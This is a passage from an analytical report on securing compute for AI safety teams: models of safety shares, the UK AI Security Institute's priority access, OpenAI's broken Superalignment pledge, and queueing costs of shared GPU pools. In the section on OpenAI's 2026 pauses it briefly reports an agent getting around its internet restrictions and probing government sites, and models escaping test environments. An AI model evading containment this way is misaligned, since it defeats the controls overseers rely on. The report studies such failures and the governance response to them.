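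Not knowing whether safety work affects capability makes little difference in the ten versions where it has no effect. With the 11.5% allowance, the chance of catastrophe in those versions is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than with the best constant choice. The gap grows to as much as 5.9 points when safety work also advances capability. Extra safety compute then speeds up development a little, so customers lose less from it than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this would have chosen more safety compute.

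This is encouraging for a guaranteed share, since the authority could promise one now and correct it later. But the test measures only the risk added by ignorance about how safety research works. Even if the regulator knows exactly how it works, the chance of catastrophe is about 6.7 percentage points higher with a constant share than with the best schedule that has a large early share. The total risk can also be high when ignorance adds little to it. In one version where danger continues after the endpoint, the promised share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%, and no other constant share within the same limits would do much better.

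Gan's timing result suggests promising a large share at the start and letting it fall later. A real project should be careful about letting the share fall, because Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends once the lab reaches the endpoint, an assumption that lowers the value of learning late. Cutting the share at a capability milestone also gives the project's head a reason to announce that the milestone has passed.

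### Whether the share or the number of chips matters

In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the safety teams' share of compute, not their number of chips. A team with 5% of 1,000 chips learns as fast as a team with 5% of 8,000. This assumption could be roughly right if stronger models take proportionally more compute to study. It is less plausible for research on small models, where eight times as many chips should allow many more experiments.

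The assumption affects the choice between a share and a cluster. Gan also gives a version of the formula in which the number of chips counts, still with diminishing returns. The table shows how fast the safety teams learn under both versions, in a project that starts with 1,000 chips and doubles its chips every six months. A value of 1 is the speed at the start with a 5% share.

| Safety allocation | At the start | After 18 months, if the share matters | After 18 months, if the number of chips matters |
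|---|---|---|---|
| 20% share, growing from 200 to 1,600 chips | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Cluster that stays at 200 chips | 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.5 |

A guaranteed share of a growing pool does better than a fixed cluster whether safety depends on the safety teams' share of computing power or on their number of chips. If the share matters, a fixed cluster becomes less adequate as the project expands. If the number of chips matters, work on a fixed cluster continues at the same pace but doesn't benefit from the expansion. A cluster that grew in proportion to the project would do as well as the guaranteed share in both cases, so this is an argument against a fixed allocation more than against safety teams having their own cluster.

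The case for spending early also weakens if learning depends on the number of chips. In the baseline, growth in compute alone makes the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute fall by at least 10% a month, as long as neither has reached a limit. When learning depends on the number of chips, that effect cancels out, because growth makes a given share more productive for both safety and customers. There is still some reason to spend early, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger. The overall risk is also lower, at 59% for full speed and 35% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

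Gan assumes throughout that the regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and can enforce the division, and that the lab has no aims of its own. The model therefore can't address the worry about the project's head that motivated a dedicated cluster.

### Britain's priority claim for a safety body

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a claim on computers it doesn't control. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and promised it priority access to the national AI supercomputers. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024), a summary for the trade association techUK, lists the creation of one of these supercomputers, Isambard-AI, among the developments in the institute's safety research.

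Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). It is part of the AI Research Resource, a pool that also includes Zenith, a supercomputer in Cambridge. The pool serves researchers, universities and businesses, according to the government's *AI Research Resource* page.

The institute's priority could mean a place at the front of the queue, a right to preempt other jobs, or a block of reserved chips. The government doesn't seem to have said publicly which of these the institute has, how many GPU-hours it covers, or who decides when the institute's work conflicts with another user's. There also seems to be no public record of how much of the pool the institute has used, or of another user having to give way to it. The arrangement is therefore evidence that a government will promise priority to a safety body, but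 not that it will keep the promise when computing power is short.

Others also have priority. In a press release, the UK government promises prioritized access for projects that align with national priorities, help deliver the government's plans, or grow the economy. The 2025 call for researchers named four priority areas, including materials discovery and defense. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. One full award equals the whole machine for almost eight days, and 48 would fill it for a year. The institute's claim is worth a great deal if it ranks above all of these, but if it is one priority among many, it could end up like the "high" setting at Ai2, which every job eventually had.

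The British pool does show how a guaranteed share can benefit from growth. In 2025 the government committed £1 billion to expand the country's AI compute twenty-fold within five years. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, a new £750 million supercomputer should join the pool in 2030. A priority claim on the whole pool would automatically cover that machine, whereas an institute with its own cluster from 2023 would need new money to keep up.

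### A share is only as firm as the authority behind it

The main weakness of a share is that whoever grants it can take it back. After a decision in another country cut British firms off from a frontier model, the University of Bristol said of renting AI from abroad that "someone else holds the off switch." Safety teams with a share depend on the head of the project in much the same way.

The head may be able to cut the safety teams' computing power without openly breaking the promise. Leaving out a new data center, counting monitoring toward the share or delivering the chips late would each look like an administrative decision.

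Defenders of a share can reply that the same authority can also take hardware. NASA's leadership used one memorandum to disband the office that managed its review boards, and the head of an AI project could reassign a cluster just as quickly if no outside body had to agree. This reply seems right if the head is determined to take the chips and willing to do so openly. It is weaker against gradual erosion, because a share that provides slightly less computing power each month is harder to notice than the reassignment of a cluster.

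A share would therefore need tighter drafting than a cluster. The rule would have to define the total as all the compute the project owns or rents, exclude monitoring, and set how quickly the safety teams must receive chips they ask for. The power to revise the share also needs a limit, since an authority that can raise it when the evidence looks bad could also use that power to lower it when a release is late. One solution is to let the head raise the share alone but require an outside board's consent for any cut, including one made by changing what counts as the total. The head might then hesitate to raise the share in an emergency because the chips could be hard to get back, so temporary increases should expire on a date set in advance.

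## Whether safety allocations survive a shortage

The best-documented test of a safety allocation took place at OpenAI between July 2023 and May 2024. The company had promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, but the team at the center of that research reportedly got one or two percent. OpenAI had promised a share of a common pool, so the case is direct evidence of how a share can fail but only indirect evidence of how a dedicated cluster would have done.

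### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) within four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it on a vast scale, which would take a lot of compute. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

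Leike said on Twitter that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). But the pledge covered only compute secured "to date", which excluded any chips OpenAI bought later. That limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which sounds like a share of everything the company would have until 2027.

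OpenAI also did not set a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which the table applies to a company that had secured 1,000 chips, all available for the full four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year | Chips in the fourth year | Total |
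|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 200 | 200 | 800 chip-years |
| 5% each year | 50 | 50 | 200 chip-years |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the rest | 10 to 20 | 140 to 170 | 200 chip-years |

A company short of chips would probably like the back-loaded schedule best, since it would give up almost none of them for three years. The schedule makes some sense, because the team would have needed most of its compute after building the automated researcher. But a team can't plan its experiments without knowing whether it will have 200 chips next year or 10.

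### What the team received

Kahn's article, published in Fortune within a week of Leike's resignation, drew on six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its chips came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings. According to the sources, leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests, although the team had far less compute than it was promised. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

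The team of about 25 people still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One source said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave more detail in an April 2026 New Yorker article about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the relevant passages. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.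 When Leike complained, Murati reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the pledge, because the company's total computing power had probably grown since July 2023. But even if it had doubled, 2% of the new total would be only 4% of the old one, so the team probably got less than it was due under the 5%-a-year reading too. OpenAI could say it was following the back-loaded schedule, but nobody seems to have reported a plan to deliver the rest later, and the team didn't last a year.

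### The dispute over whom the promise covered

After disbanding the team, OpenAI described the promise more broadly. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that the company was still keeping it. Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise.

The original wording doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never only for Superalignment. However, the company dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Counting ordinary product safety toward the 20% therefore seems hard to justify.

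A company's safety share can vary greatly with what it counts as safety work. Suppose a company with 1,000 chips gives 15 to its superintelligence team, 30 to other alignment research and 120 to safety work on its products. Its safety share is 1.5% if it counts only the superintelligence team, 4.5% if it adds the other alignment research and 16.5% if it also includes product safety. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that show which of these cases it resembles.

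The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still argue that it hasn't broken the promise as worded. It could also meet the promise fairly easily by now, since a fifth of its 2023 compute must be a small part of what it has today. But getting the compute later would not have helped a team that wanted to run experiments in 2023.

### Why the team didn't get its compute

Vague wording made the promise easy to neglect. A dedicated cluster would have helped, because the team would have known within months whether 200 particular chips had arrived. But a promise of "a cluster" can also be vague, and OpenAI could have kept one by handing over its oldest machines. A well-written priority claim would have specified the total, the amount due each quarter, the generation of chips, and which work counted. However, Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, not that he had misread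 it. Better wording might therefore have exposed the failure sooner without preventing it.

A priority claim would have helped most by limiting executives' discretion over extra requests. If the team was due 50 chips and was using 15, the scheduler could have approved its next 35 automatically, and executives would have decided only on requests above 50. A dedicated cluster would have given the team the same freedom up to the cluster's size, but the team would have had to ask for anything more, like everyone else. Either arrangement would also have needed to last longer than a quarter, because under OpenAI's system the team had to win approval for its allocation again every quarter.

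The team's weak standing is harder to fix. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The company soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its allocation. A dedicated cluster would probably have protected the team for a while, because the team would have kept its chips until somebody ordered it to give them up. A team that has to bargain for its allocation every quarter is much more exposed to the loss of one advocate.

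Another source disagreed, saying the problems had existed from the start. If so, the team was short of compute even when Sutskever, one of its leaders, was both chief scientist and a board member. Its supply may have been poor at first and worse later. Kahn's article gives no figures for before and after November, so it is hard to tell how much Sutskever's standing helped the team get compute.

A cluster or priority claim that belonged only to OpenAI's Superalignment team would have ended when the company disbanded the team. Computing power promised to a type of research instead of a team can outlast a reorganization, but a company can satisfy that promise by relabeling other work. A single project could reduce both problems by naming an outside body that must approve who gets the chips whenever the project dissolves or merges a safety team.

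The last explanation is that OpenAI really didn't have enough chips. It has remained short of them even with a much larger supply. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). The company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

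Commercial teams can lose chips too. ThePrint reported that in March 2026 OpenAI moved computing power from Sora, its video-generation app, to Codex, its coding agent. Sora had Disney as a partner, and OpenAI later wound it down. This suggests that leadership takes chips from whatever it values less at the time, whether or not that is safety research.

In a shortage, an allocation rule can only determine who goes without chips. Scarcity is a better excuse for refusing a safety team 20% of a company's chips than for refusing it 5%. If a company has 1,000 chips, raising the team's share from 20 to 200 takes about 18% of the other teams' chips, while raising it from 20 to 50 takes about 3%. OpenAI could probably have found 3% if its leaders had wanted to, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why the team stayed at one or two percent.

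### Promises that are best to make and later best to break

An allocation can fail even if it is clearly worded and sincerely made. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose that in January the head of a single project wants to recruit good safety researchers. They will join only if they expect to have 200 chips for testing before a release in June. Recruiting them is worth 50 to the head, in arbitrary units, perhaps because governments will then fund the project. In June, the head values the tests at 10, but giving up the chips delays the release, and the head values avoiding that delay at 30.

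| The head's choice | Recruits | Tests | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the promise and keep it | 50 | 10 | −30 | 30 |
| Make the promise and break it | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

In January, the head does better by making the promise and keeping it than by making no promise. By June, the researchers have already joined, so the head has the 50 either way. The head would now lose 20 by keeping the promise and lose nothing by breaking it, so the head breaks it. If the researchers foresee this, they don't join, and the head gets 0 instead of 30. The head would be better off with a promise that nobody could break. This is a useful argument to put to a project's leaders at the start, when they still need to attract staff and money.

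A record of keeping the promise in ordinary months is therefore weak evidence that the head will keep it in a shortage. If nobody else urgently needs the chips, the head might lose only 5 by giving them up and gain 10 from the tests. The head would then keep the promise every month without any rule, until a shortage raised the loss above 10.

The head will keep the promise in June only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 20. If openly taking over a dedicated cluster causes embarrassment equal to a penalty of 10, the head will still take it over. A penalty of 25 would be enough to prevent this, but not if the loss from delay is 60 instead of 30. Protection that works in a mild shortage can therefore fail in a severe one, and a legal requirement for outside consent is probably better than relying on embarrassment.

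Reputation can also help. If breaking the promise would ruin next year's recruitment, at a loss of 30, the head should keep it. But reputation works less well in a single project than in a company, because researchers can't leave for a domestic competitor. It also works badly near the end of the project, when the head may think the next release is the last one that matters.

The project could instead make the release depend on the tests. Refusing the chips would then save no time, because the release couldn't go ahead without the results. OpenAI suggested a similar rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a rule like this, development teams would want the safety teams to have enough chips, at least for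 the required tests.

A requirement of this kind does much less for research that no release depends on. Kahn reported that when the Superalignment team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones. A guaranteed quantity of compute therefore matters most for long-term alignment research, which no one needs to meet a deadline.

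Time inconsistency fits part of the OpenAI story. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which means OpenAI got much of the benefit before it had to deliver many chips. But the theory assumes the promise was worth keeping when OpenAI made it. Murati's reported answer, and the source who said the trouble began at the start, fit better with a promise that nobody had budgeted for. A binding rule would have helped in that case too. If OpenAI had needed to hand over the chips in July 2023, it would probably have promised less, and the team would have been better off receiving 5% than with an undelivered 20%.

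### OpenAI's merger and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

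There is no public evidence that the merger changed any team's compute. An executive responsible for both kinds of work can move chips to or from a safety team without negotiating with another department. The safety teams did lose some of the managerial independence that the National Academies recommended for software checkers, so they probably depend more on one person's judgment.

They still seem to have some influence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Still, a company that will delay a major release over safety concerns might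 also give up chips for the same reason.

The August pause is better evidence that a safety promise can hold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. When Astra appeared to reach that level for hacking, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks.

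The framework specified what would trigger a pause and what OpenAI would then do, whereas the 2023 pledge had no delivery date before the end of its fourth year. This may partly explain why OpenAI followed the framework but did not keep the pledge. But OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face had given it other reasons to slow down.

It is less clear that the chips freed by the pause went to alignment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety", which is consistent with its decision to move safety and alignment work into its secure environments first. But increases for other models offset most of that month's drop in chips for Astra-class reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of those increases was for alignment. Safety work probably got a larger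 share of a smaller Astra program, while most of the freed chips went to other models.

OpenAI announced another pause on September 25, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

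This pause stopped evaluations of the newest models as well as training, while ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Some safety tests therefore presumably stopped too. Even a team with plenty of chips couldn't have run them, because it lacked an environment secure enough to hold the model. The same article reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its models escaped from test environments during evaluations with outside partners. That is a substantial shift of staff, but it is unclear whether any chips moved with them.

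A pause in training is an imperfect test of whether a safety allocation survives a shortage, because it frees chips that development teams would otherwise be using. A safety team might get enough computing power during a pause and too little in the weeks before a release. A single project could decide in advance that safety teams get first use of any chips a pause frees, until training resumes. This would be one of the easier promises to keep, since development teams couldn't use those chips for the paused runs.

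### How far the OpenAI case generalizes

The Superalignment case is good evidence that a safety team publicly promised a percentage of computing power can end up with very little of it within a year, even with a famous scientist in charge. It doesn't show how often this happens, because broken promises make better news stories than kept ones and the detailed accounts come from a single company.

Those accounts rest on few sources. Kahn spoke to six people and The New Yorker to four, and some may be the same people. OpenAI has published no usage records that could confirm or refute the 1–2% figure. Leike's public complaint is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but the exact percentage is less certain.

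The case also can't show that a dedicated cluster would have done better, because OpenAI never promised one. If most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, having particular machines was not much of an advantage. The failure is strongest as evidence against a share with no schedule, no definition of what counts toward it, and nobody outside the company's leadership to enforce it.

A single project would have no domestic rival to race, which could make a safety allocation easier to keep, although a foreign rival could create the same pressure. OpenAI's failure became public because people resigned and talked to reporters, even though many feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Staff of a secret government program might face prison for doing the same. A single project that copied OpenAI's wording would probably get a similar result, and outsiders might take much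 longer to find out.

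## What idle hardware and queues cost

Reserving chips for the safety teams protects their computing power from the project's leaders, but those chips will sometimes sit idle while development jobs wait. The project loses that capacity even in weeks when nobody tries to take the chips. In a common pool, any free chip can run the next job, but how long the safety teams wait depends on their place in the queue.

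### Why pooling shortens queues

A job that arrives when every chip is busy has to wait for a running job to end, and one ends sooner in a larger pool. If each job needs one block of chips and takes a day on average, a block comes free about every two hours when 12 are busy and about every 14 minutes when 100 are busy.

With separate clusters, jobs can also queue for one while chips sit idle in the other. If the safety teams own 12 blocks and need 15 on a day when the development teams leave 6 unused, three safety jobs wait even though the idle blocks could run them.

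### A pool of 100 blocks

Suppose a project has 100 equal blocks of chips. Development jobs would keep 85 of them busy on average, and safety jobs 10. The project could give the safety teams a cluster of 12 blocks and leave 88 for development, or run all 100 as a pool. Five blocks are idle on average either way, so pooling changes how long jobs wait but doesn't get more work done in the long run.

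The usual tool for estimating the wait is the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges. It gives the probability C that a new job finds every block busy:

C = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here c is the number of blocks, and a is the load, meaning the average number of blocks the jobs would keep busy. C is 0.45 for the safety cluster, 0.66 for the development cluster and 0.51 for the pool. If jobs run in order of arrival, the average wait is C ÷ (c − a) average job lengths. For each of the separate clusters, the wait is about 0.22 job lengths.

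In a pool, the project can also rank the jobs. Suppose a higher-ranked job goes to the front of the queue but never interrupts a running one. Cobham was the first to work out the average waits under such a rule, according to Zuk and Kirszenblat (2023), in *Explicit Results for the Distributions of Queue Lengths*. Kella and Yechiali (1985), in *Waiting Times in the Non-Preemptive Priority M/M/C Queue*, later derived the full spread of waiting times for the case where all jobs take equally long on average. Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of course notes, gives the average wait as

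W = [C ÷ (cμ)] ÷ [(1 − σ₁)(1 − σ₂)]

W is the average wait for one class of jobs, such as safety jobs. C and c are the same as before, for the whole pool. μ is the number of jobs that one block finishes per unit of time, which is 1 if the unit is the average job length. σ₁ is the fraction of the pool that higher-ranked jobs use, and σ₂ is σ₁ plus the fraction that this class uses.

For this pool, C ÷ (cμ) is about 0.0051. If safety jobs go first, σ₁ is 0 and σ₂ is 0.10, so they wait 0.0051 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.006 job lengths. If they go last, σ₁ is 0.85 and σ₂ is 0.95, so they wait 0.0051 ÷ (0.15 × 0.05), or about 0.68 job lengths. If all jobs have equal priority, they form one class that uses 0.95 of the pool, and each waits about 0.10 job lengths.

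| Arrangement (waits in average job lengths) | Safety wait | Development wait | Safety wait if the development load rises to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters of 12 and 88 blocks | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pool, safety first | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Pool, equal treatment | 0.10 | 0.10 | Grows until the shortage ends |
| Pool, development first | 0.68 | 0.03 | Hardly any safety jobs start |

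If the average job takes a day, the safety teams wait more than five hours in their own cluster, eight minutes in a pool where they go first, and sixteen hours in a pool where they go last. Their priority in a pool therefore affects the wait more than whether they share hardware. Moving from their own cluster to a pool with equal treatment roughly halves the wait, while moving from last place to first in a pool cuts it by a factor of 120.

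When safety jobs go first, a day-long development job waits only about 16 minutes longer than it would under equal treatment. The reason is a conservation law, which Technion proves for a single server: changing the order of jobs can't change the sum of the classes' waits, weighted by their loads. The waits in the pool follow the same arithmetic. The development load is 8.5 times the safety load, so each hour cut from the wait for safety jobs adds only about seven minutes to the wait for development jobs. Putting development first shortens the wait for its jobs by about an hour and a half but lengthens the wait for safety jobs by almost fourteen hours.

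Technion also gives a rule for choosing the order. If all jobs take equally long on average, the project minimizes the total loss from waiting by putting first the class that loses most from each hour of delay. Safety jobs should therefore go first if delaying one does more harm than delaying a development job of the same size. That seems likely just before a release, when a late test result can't affect the release decision, but it is less obvious for a long interpretability study.

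The last column of the table is closer to a project whose teams always want more chips than it has, as Ai2's researchers do. If development jobs alone could fill 110 blocks, their queue keeps growing. Safety jobs with priority still wait only for the next free block. Without priority, a day-long safety job submitted on the tenth day of the shortage would wait about two days. In a long shortage, a dedicated cluster is therefore better than a pool without priority, but worse than a pool that honors safety jobs' priority.

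The safety teams could also shorten their queue by owning more hardware. With 13 blocks, their wait falls to about 0.10, but the development teams' wait rises to 0.38. The safety teams would need 17 blocks to wait as little as they would at the front of the pool's queue. The development teams would then have 83 blocks for a load of 85, so their queue would grow indefinitely.

Preemption would shorten the safety teams' wait further. In a Technion example with ten servers and jobs of about a minute, it cuts the favored class's average wait from 2.2 seconds to 0.09 and raises the other class's from 7.3 seconds to about 10. In a pool of 100 blocks, small safety jobs would gain little because they already wait only minutes, but preemption should matter more for jobs that need many blocks at once.

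### Jobs that need many chips at once

The formula assumes that each job needs one block, but a training job usually needs all of its chips at the same time. Suppose a safety job at the front of the queue needs 10 blocks and arrives when all 100 are busy. The scheduler has to hold each block that comes free until it has 10. This takes about 0.10 job lengths, and the held blocks could have done about half an average job in the meantime. A safety job that needs 50 blocks waits about 0.69 job lengths, and the held blocks could have done about 19 average jobs.

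The dedicated cluster is worse for large jobs. If 10 of its 12 blocks are busy, a job that needs 10 blocks waits about 1.4 job lengths, and a job that needs 50 can't run.

Larger jobs also wait longer on real clusters. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a Princeton University cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in the fall of 2024. The median wait was almost two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied a shared Microsoft cluster in late 2017. For jobs that needed more than eight GPUs, 97.9% of the delays came from fragmentation, where the free chips are too scattered to use, and 2.1% came from the rules for dividing the cluster fairly. Fragmentation is one reason a quota can turn out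 worse than a private cluster.

A scheduler can let small jobs run on chips that a large job is waiting for, but then the large job may wait far too long. In *Kant*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8,000-GPU training cluster with a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE. Jobs that needed 1,024 or 2,048 GPUs waited much longer when small jobs could pass them and were never stopped. Waits stayed stable when small jobs could still pass but the scheduler stopped them once the large job had waited too long. That rule also raised the share of chip time in use by about 3.6% compared with strict order of arrival. A safety team with large jobs therefore needs some right to preempt smaller jobs, even if it is first in line.

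### Bursts before a release

The formula also assumes that jobs arrive independently at a steady average rate. Safety tests often arrive in batches, because they wait for the same checkpoint. Suppose 30 one-block tests become ready to run at once. In an empty 12-block cluster, the last test starts after about 1.5 job lengths. In a full 100-block pool where safety goes first, it starts after about 0.3 job lengths. If development goes first, no safety tests start until the development teams stop filling the pool, and a shared release deadline tends to keep it full.

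Even without a deadline, measured waits can differ greatly from the formula's predictions. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, compared waits predicted by a version of Erlang C with waits measured on a small test cluster. As long as demand stayed below capacity, the formula overestimated the average wait by a factor of 2.3 to 18. In one run with a target load of 75% of capacity, 80 randomly timed jobs produced a load of 116%, and jobs that took about 20 seconds waited 50 seconds on average. The figures in the table are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting the wait in a given week.

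### Evaluation at the back of the queue

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of a pool that put tests last. The paper covers Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center, from March to August 2023. Two of Acme's clusters, with 4,704 GPUs between them, were for developing language models. In one of them, Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs but used only 0.8% of the chip time. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0% of the chip time.

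Evaluation jobs were short and typically needed fewer than four GPUs, yet they waited longer than any other kind. The laboratory had reserved most of the capacity for pretraining, and evaluation jobs, which had a lower priority, ran on whatever was left. Researchers typically submitted them in batches, which made the queue longer.

These were mostly ordinary performance tests, such as the coding benchmark HumanEval, rather than tests for dangerous behavior. The study is therefore evidence of how a laboratory ranks small jobs when training is its priority, not of how it treats safety teams. It also predates tests in which AI agents work on long tasks, so 0.8% is probably far too low an estimate of what evaluation needs now.

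Still, the laboratory could have shortened these waits with few GPUs. Evaluation used 0.8% of chip time, or at most 19 of Kalos's 2,416 GPUs on average, so a reserved partition of 40 GPUs would have covered twice the average demand with less than 2% of the cluster. A partition might have worked better than preemption there, because a pretraining job that runs on hundreds of GPUs has to stop if it loses four of them. Hu and colleagues considered preemption impractical for language-model work because of the high overhead of restarting a stopped job.

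Better software would have helped too. A HumanEval test spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19.0% checking the programs the model had written. The GPU did useful work for only about half the time the job held it. Hu and colleagues finished a set of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast by separating these steps and balancing the work across GPUs. A safety team should probably make this kind of improvement before it asks for more chips.

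### Holding chips for a planned run

A project can also reserve chips for one large job at a set time. This also leaves chips idle, because the scheduler has to clear them in advance. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulator that replayed records of real jobs. The scheduler received notice at 18:00 that a training run would need more than 1,200 servers, with eight GPUs each, at 22:00. As it emptied the servers, the share of the cluster with jobs on it fell from 90% to below 50%.

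This matters more for shorter runs. In a cluster of 2,000 nodes, a steady fall in utilization from 90% to 50% over four hours would waste about 1,600 node-hours. That would add only about 0.2% to the 864,000 node-hours of a month-long training run on 1,200 nodes, but almost 6% to a one-day safety test on the same nodes. Reserving a pool for short tests on many chips therefore wastes a relatively large share of computing time, yet safety teams need such tests before a release. A dedicated cluster would avoid the waste from clearing other jobs, but it would have to be large enough for the test and might have little to do between tests.

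The scheduler in the simulation reduced the waste by predicting how long each job would take. It let short jobs use the reserved nodes if they would probably finish before 22:00. Without these predictions, both idle time and queueing increased. Many evaluation jobs are short enough to fit such gaps, so safety teams could make good use of the hours before a large training run. They couldn't rely on those hours for work with a deadline, because the development teams would decide when the gaps appeared.

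### How full a pool really is

The fair comparison for idle chips in a safety cluster is a real pool, which also has some idle chips. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2025 that jobs held about 93% of the chips in a small cluster for running models while no jobs were waiting. In their 8,000-GPU training cluster, packing jobs more tightly cut the share of partly used nodes from an average of 8.5% to below 1%, which raised the share of chips in use by about 4.6%.

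A job can hold a chip without using much of it. At Princeton, Sheinberg and colleagues found that GPUs ran at only 29% of their computing capacity while people waited days for them. Jobs that never used their GPU took up 2.8% of the reserved time. The university ran many small scientific jobs, so an AI project would probably do better. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that a Japanese project used to develop a medical language model, jobs on 17 to 32 nodes had a median utilization of 98.4%. Small jobs spent most of their time below 20% utilization.

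The answer also depends on the measure. Sheinberg and colleagues showed that a common monitoring tool counts a GPU as fully used even if only one of its 108 processors is working. At Acme, the median GPU was 97% to 99% busy by the usual measure, but its processors were active only about 40% of the time.

By almost any such measure, large training runs will look efficient and small safety tests wasteful. A project that kept moving chips to whoever used them most intensively would therefore tend to take them away from safety testing, however valuable the tests were. A fairer measure would be how much the project would lose if a safety test were delayed by a week.

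### When idle chips are insurance

A project can roughly estimate the cost of idle safety chips. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a paper on planning how many chips a service needs, cites a survey in which an H100, a common AI chip, rented for $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. In the 100-block example, a sixth of the safety cluster is idle on average. For a cluster of 200 H100s, that idle time would cost about $435,000 to $2 million a year at those prices. In a single project, the actual loss is the development work the chips would have done, which could be worth more than the rental price in a shortage and almost nothing when demand is low.

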